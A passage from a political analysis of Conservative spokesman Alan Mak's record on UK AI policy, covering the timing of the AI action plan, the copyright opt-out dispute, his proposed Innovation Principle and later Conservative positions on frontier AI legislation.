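Mak did better in July, after the spending review. On 8 and 9 July he submitted nine questions that covered individual recommendations, including those on skills, privacy and international computing partnerships. In one, he asked what progress Kyle had made. In her reply, Clark listed two meetings of the AI Energy Council, an agreement with the AI company Anthropic and the opening of applications for growth zones (Parallel Parliament, 2025). She added that the government had announced £2 billion for AI up to 2029–30, which would include the twentyfold expansion of the AI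 Research Resource.

This was the first total Mak had obtained for the plan, five months after he first asked. Clark did not break it down by recommendation or say whether it included the Edinburgh machine. The list of progress was also rather thin for six months' work, as two of its three items were meetings and an application process.

The government repeated answers again in July. It gave identical replies to two questions about international partnerships, which was reasonable because the questions were almost the same. But when Mak asked for its "mission-focused plans", a separate recommendation, it repeated its reply to his question about the long-term computing strategy. Kyle had promised that strategy for the spring, and the reply postponed it until "the end of the summer", so Mak was right to complain of a delay in this case.

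### Was the action plan late?

Mak told the Commons in January that the plan "was ready last September and due to be published last November" and that it was three months late, a figure he repeated on his website. He also suggested, without giving evidence, that ministers had picked the day to distract from the Chancellor's difficulties.

The September date has some basis, since Clifford had to deliver his recommendations by then. But neither Kyle's statement of July 2024 nor the terms of reference set a publication date, and Mak's November date has no known official source. Even if November is right, publication on 13 January was only six to eleven weeks late. A delay of three months fits better if Mak was counting from Clifford's September deadline, but that assumes the government should have published the plan as soon as it received it.

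Ministers' statements suggest that the plan took longer than they expected. On 5 November Kyle told the Lords committee that it would appear "shortly". On 3 December he told MPs that it was reaching the stage where the government could "start to consider" releasing it, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), which sounds further from publication than "shortly". When a peer asked again, Patrick Vallance replied on 2 January that the plan would come "soon", and it was published soon afterwards.

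It is less certain that the plan was ready in September. Kyle also told the Lords committee in November that Clifford's work would be "reporting in due course", which suggests Clifford had not yet handed it over. But Kyle added that he was already preparing to respond to some of the recommendations. Clifford may have missed his deadline, or he may have met it and waited while departments agreed their response. The government would be responsible for most of the delay only if Clifford had met his deadline.

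The date of submission would have shown which it was, and Mak was right to ask for it. Kyle ignored the charge of lateness in January, and Clark did not give the date when she was asked for it in February. Mak had good grounds for calling the plan slow, but he never established that it was three months late, and ministers neither accepted nor rebutted the charge.

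## The copyright dispute and what the Conservatives proposed instead

Mak also accused Labour of delay over copyright, and the subject led to his most awkward exchange with Kyle. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In December 2024 the government began consulting on an opt-out, which would let companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner reserved the right. Under an opt-in, companies would have to get the owner's permission first.

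### "I am not in government"

The Commons debated the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 12 February 2025, two weeks before the consultation closed. MPs and peers were using amendments to the bill to press the government on copyright, although the bill itself did not introduce the opt-out. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, Mak welcomed the parts that the Conservatives had first proposed, such as a digital map of underground pipes and cables. He called Labour's approach to AI and copyright "a total failure".

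He asked why Labour had waited six months to consult and then started just as the Christmas break began. He slightly exaggerated the delay, since Labour took office in July. He also complained that Parliament was amending the bill during the consultation, so MPs and peers would settle their positions before ministers had considered the responses. This objection was stronger, because the government largely controlled both timetables. James Frith, a Labour MP, retorted that the Conservatives had caused much of the creative industries' anxiety by failing to deal with the issue in office.

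Mak said making journalists, songwriters and film-makers opt out was "not the solution". He warned that it could bring Britain close to the EU's copyright rules, under which it is unclear what counts as a valid reservation of rights. An AI company might therefore ignore a reservation it considers invalid and leave the owner to go to court.

Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party asked whether the Conservatives now opposed the opt-out, since their MPs had seemed to favour it in a debate a few weeks earlier. Mak replied that the creative industries considered it unfit for purpose. Kyle said this did not answer Wishart and asked whether Mak himself agreed with the opt-out. Mak told him to listen to the industry. Kyle then asked for a yes or no, and Mak said there was no point in asking him because "I am not in government".

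Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, later gave him another chance to clarify. He said the Conservatives would respond once the consultation had closed, calling this "the proper order in this House". Collins said her party opposed the opt-out because opting out is harder for small businesses and individual artists.

Mak had already said the opt-out was not the solution, so although an opposition spokesman may reasonably wait for a consultation to finish, it is hard to see what he still needed to learn before opposing it. He may have wanted to avoid choosing between AI companies and the creative industries, since he was courting both. He did support a Conservative proposal for international technical standards on watermarks, which can help show where content came from but do not settle whether a company needs permission to train on it. In a press release about the speech, Mak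 quoted parts of his replies to Wishart and Kyle as criticisms of Labour and left out their questions.

He ended the speech with eight "acts of harm" that he said Labour had committed against science and technology, and Alan Mak repeated them on his website. Two were the cuts to computing funds. The others were:

- the rise in employers' national insurance
- the loss of AstraZeneca's investment
- an AI plan with no new funding and two new quangos
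- Starmer's absence from the Paris summit
- the end of Conservative plans for a national maths academy
- alignment with the EU's "failing approach" to AI and copyright.

In the last item he treated a proposal as a decision. Earlier in the same speech he had said only that the opt-out "could" align Britain with the EU, and the consultation was still open. The list did not include the frontier AI bill, which was understandable in mid-February, before the press had reported the first delay.

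The Commons passed the bill at third reading on 7 May, more than two months after the consultation closed. Mak said Labour had let down "our content creators" on copyright, women and girls on sex and gender, and children on social media safety, according to Parallel Parliament. He still did not say whether he supported the opt-out, either then or on 4 February 2026, when he asked Liz Kendall from the back benches to accept that uncertainty over copyright was driving AI and creative jobs abroad. Parallel Parliament shows that Kendall cited 15,000 jobs from AI growth zones and said ministers were meeting both industries to find a solution, but gave no date.

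Mak was right that the opt-out lacked support. In July 2026 a minister told the Lords the government had acknowledged in March that neither the creative industries nor the technology industry backed its earlier approach, according to UK Parliament. She said work on a replacement would continue "over the summer and beyond". By then, the uncertainty Mak complained of had lasted two years under Labour.

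### Regulation as a last resort

Mak was clearer about AI regulation in general, though he deliberately offered more principles than policies. In his ConservativeHome article, he explained that Badenoch had won the leadership by promising to settle principles first and develop policies over time. He listed five objectives for his brief, including a "smart state" that avoids over-regulation.

In January 2025 Mak urged Starmer to continue the Conservatives' Smarter Regulation programme, which treated new rules as a last resort. He called Britain's freedom from the EU's AI Act a "Brexit benefit" and claimed that even the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had admitted the EU's approach made it uncompetitive. Mak did not say whether he supported a narrow law for a few frontier developers, which would be compatible with rejecting the EU's broad one.

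Mak had long disliked EU regulation. In *Masters of the Revolution*, Mak (2016) urged Britain to abandon the EU's precautionary principle. As he described it, the principle requires inventors to prove that a new product is harmless wherever some risk exists, even without scientific consensus that it may do harm. He blamed it for making the chemical company BASF and the agricultural company Monsanto stop research on genetically modified crops in Europe. In a column about the report for the newspaper City AM, *Shelve the EU’s anti-innovation precautionary principle*, he summed up the EU's attitude as "hold back; don't innovate".

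In the 2016 report he supported a standing commission to study AI's social, ethical and legal effects, and said Britain should consider how it might regulate AI in future. He also wanted the government to resist "aggressive limits on innovation".

### An Innovation Principle in law

Mak made his one specific proposal for a new law in *London needs the Conservatives to restore its tech crown* in May 2025. He called for a "UK Innovation Principle" that would oblige regulators to weigh a new technology's economic and social benefits against its risks, and he wanted it in the next session of Parliament.

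For example, an AI tool that looks for tumours in chest scans will sometimes miss one. Under a strict precautionary rule, that possibility is enough to keep the tool out of hospitals until its maker proves it safe. Under Mak's duty, the regulator would also have to consider what patients lose by waiting, such as earlier diagnoses. It could still refuse approval if it judged the risk too high, but not because of doubt alone. A company could probably challenge in court a refusal that took no account of the benefits.

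Mak gave the idea only two sentences. The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank that supported his 2016 report, had published a fuller version four years earlier in *A British Innovation Principle* (2021). It proposed the principle as a balance to the precautionary principle. It suggested a legal duty on regulators but advised against a general one on ministers making policy and legislation. Mak's duty would also have applied to regulators, so it would not have bound ministers deciding whether to introduce a frontier AI bill.

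The best argument for such a duty is that regulators have reason to be too cautious. The public blames them when an approved product hurts someone, but few people notice the patients whom a delayed product could have helped. King's College London's *Lord Willetts sets out vision for pro-innovation regulation to boost UK growth* reports a similar view from Lord Willetts, a former Conservative science minister who took up a post at the government's Regulatory Innovation Office in 2025. He thinks regulators concentrate on narrowly defined risks and struggle to assess wider benefits. The Chemical Industries Association, whose members would gain from easier approvals, argues that without the principle officials systematically consider only health and the environment.

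It is less clear that British AI regulation needed this remedy. According to the IEA's *The case for a British Innovation Principle*, the precautionary principle is not a general rule of British policy and applies mostly to the environment and climate. Many regulators already had a "growth duty" to consider economic growth, and ministers were discussing guidance and reporting on that duty in HM Government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023). Mak did not explain what his duty would add. The IEA also acknowledges that the EU, whose caution he wanted to escape, had introduced its own innovation principle.

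His account of precaution was also rather crude. Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, complained in 2016 that even academic critics often ignore the form precaution takes in a particular setting. Precaution can mean more testing or closer monitoring instead of a ban.

For frontier AI, the main weakness of a duty to weigh benefits against risks is that no existing regulator decides whether a company may train or release a frontier model. That decision would remain entirely with the company. The duty might improve the approval of a hospital's AI tool, but it would not make a developer test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

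The weighing would also be much harder, because a regulator can estimate how many tumours a tool misses, but nobody can confidently estimate the chance that people lose control of a future model. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

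The principle is still compatible with a frontier AI bill. If Parliament created a frontier regulator, the duty Mak proposed could stop it from blocking useful models on weak evidence. He could have proposed the two together, which would have answered the charge that he had no plan for the most powerful systems.

### How far Mak spoke for his party

After Mak left the front bench, his party spoke more openly about the missing bill. On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Ben Spencer, who had worked with Mak on the data bill, spoke for the Conservatives. Parallel Parliament (2025) records him calling the government "completely inconsistent" on AI legislation. He reminded ministers that they had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and said they had repeatedly delayed them. He argued that the uncertainty was damaging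 public trust and business investment.

Mak had made this complaint only in a line of a press statement. But Spencer, like Mak, did not say whether his party wanted the bill. He warned against following the EU and said it was naive to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI, so Britain had to develop its own capabilities quickly. That is a reason to doubt treaties, but it does not show that Britain would be wrong to test models before release. He also asked how the government would secure "lawful access to reliable datasets for training", which is what AI companies want from copyright reform. Narayan replied for the government that the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use.

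Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had been more direct. On 21 July 2025, the day before Mak left his post, Holmes asked when the government would publish its consultation on AI legislation and when a bill would follow (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He asked again in November (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate*, 2025).

Holmes wants a much broader law than Labour promised. He has his own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill and has proposed that every organisation that develops, deploys or uses AI should have an "AI responsible officer". Mak had accused Labour of planning wide-ranging AI regulation, but Holmes's proposal fits that description better than Labour's did.

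Holmes opened a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 by calling for a law that would apply common principles to AI across the economy. Parallel Parliament (2026) shows how much the other Conservatives differed:

- Lord Harper, a former minister, wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. He opposed a single AI regulator.
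- Baroness Harding wanted a commission like the Warnock committee, which studied human embryology in the 1980s. She doubted that individual regulators could settle the moral and economic questions alone, and called doing nothing "really dangerous".
- Lord Black, who chairs the News Media Association, said legislation was long overdue, and asked for AI companies' web crawlers to identify themselves so that publishers could enforce their copyright.
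- Lord Young of Acton opposed more regulation because the cost of compliance would favour large companies over new ones. He preferred a framework agreed with the United States.
- Lord Markham, speaking from the front bench, accepted the need for controls on some dangers, including advice on biological weapons, but wanted each regulator to handle AI in its own field.

Harper's plan could accommodate Mak's Innovation Principle fairly easily, and Markham's position was close to the one Mak had defended. Young trusted companies more than either did. He argued that Anthropic's decision to let the AI Security Institute test its Mythos model showed that developers have a commercial reason to take safety seriously. One company's choice is weak evidence for that, and Lord Watson, a Labour peer, pointed out in the same debate that a more profit-driven company might choose differently.

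Watson also asked most directly why his own government had dropped binding rules for frontier developers. Harper later pressed Baroness Lloyd, the minister, to explain the change of approach, but he wrongly described the original promise as a "cross-sector" law. Lloyd defended regulation at the point of use. According to Westminster Brief, Holmes then asked what happens where no competent regulator exists. The lack of a regulator is the difficulty with frontier training, and it applies to Markham's approach as much as to Labour's. Lloyd spoke about balancing consistency with rules suited to each sector, but did not say who would fill such a gap.

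In July, Badenoch took a position closer to Mak's than to Holmes's. Koopman (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch*, reported her warning that too much regulation could stop AI companies from coming to Britain. She wanted cheaper industrial energy and stronger capital markets, and said of AI, "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it." She was probably talking about the spread of the technology, not about models escaping their operators. Even so, the remark contrasts with the principle Burnham set out in November, in the Prime Minister's Office summary, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. By December, though, the parties' leaders were not far apart on legislation. Constantin reported that Reynolds made much the same case as Badenoch, arguing that a British law could cost the country access to the newest models.
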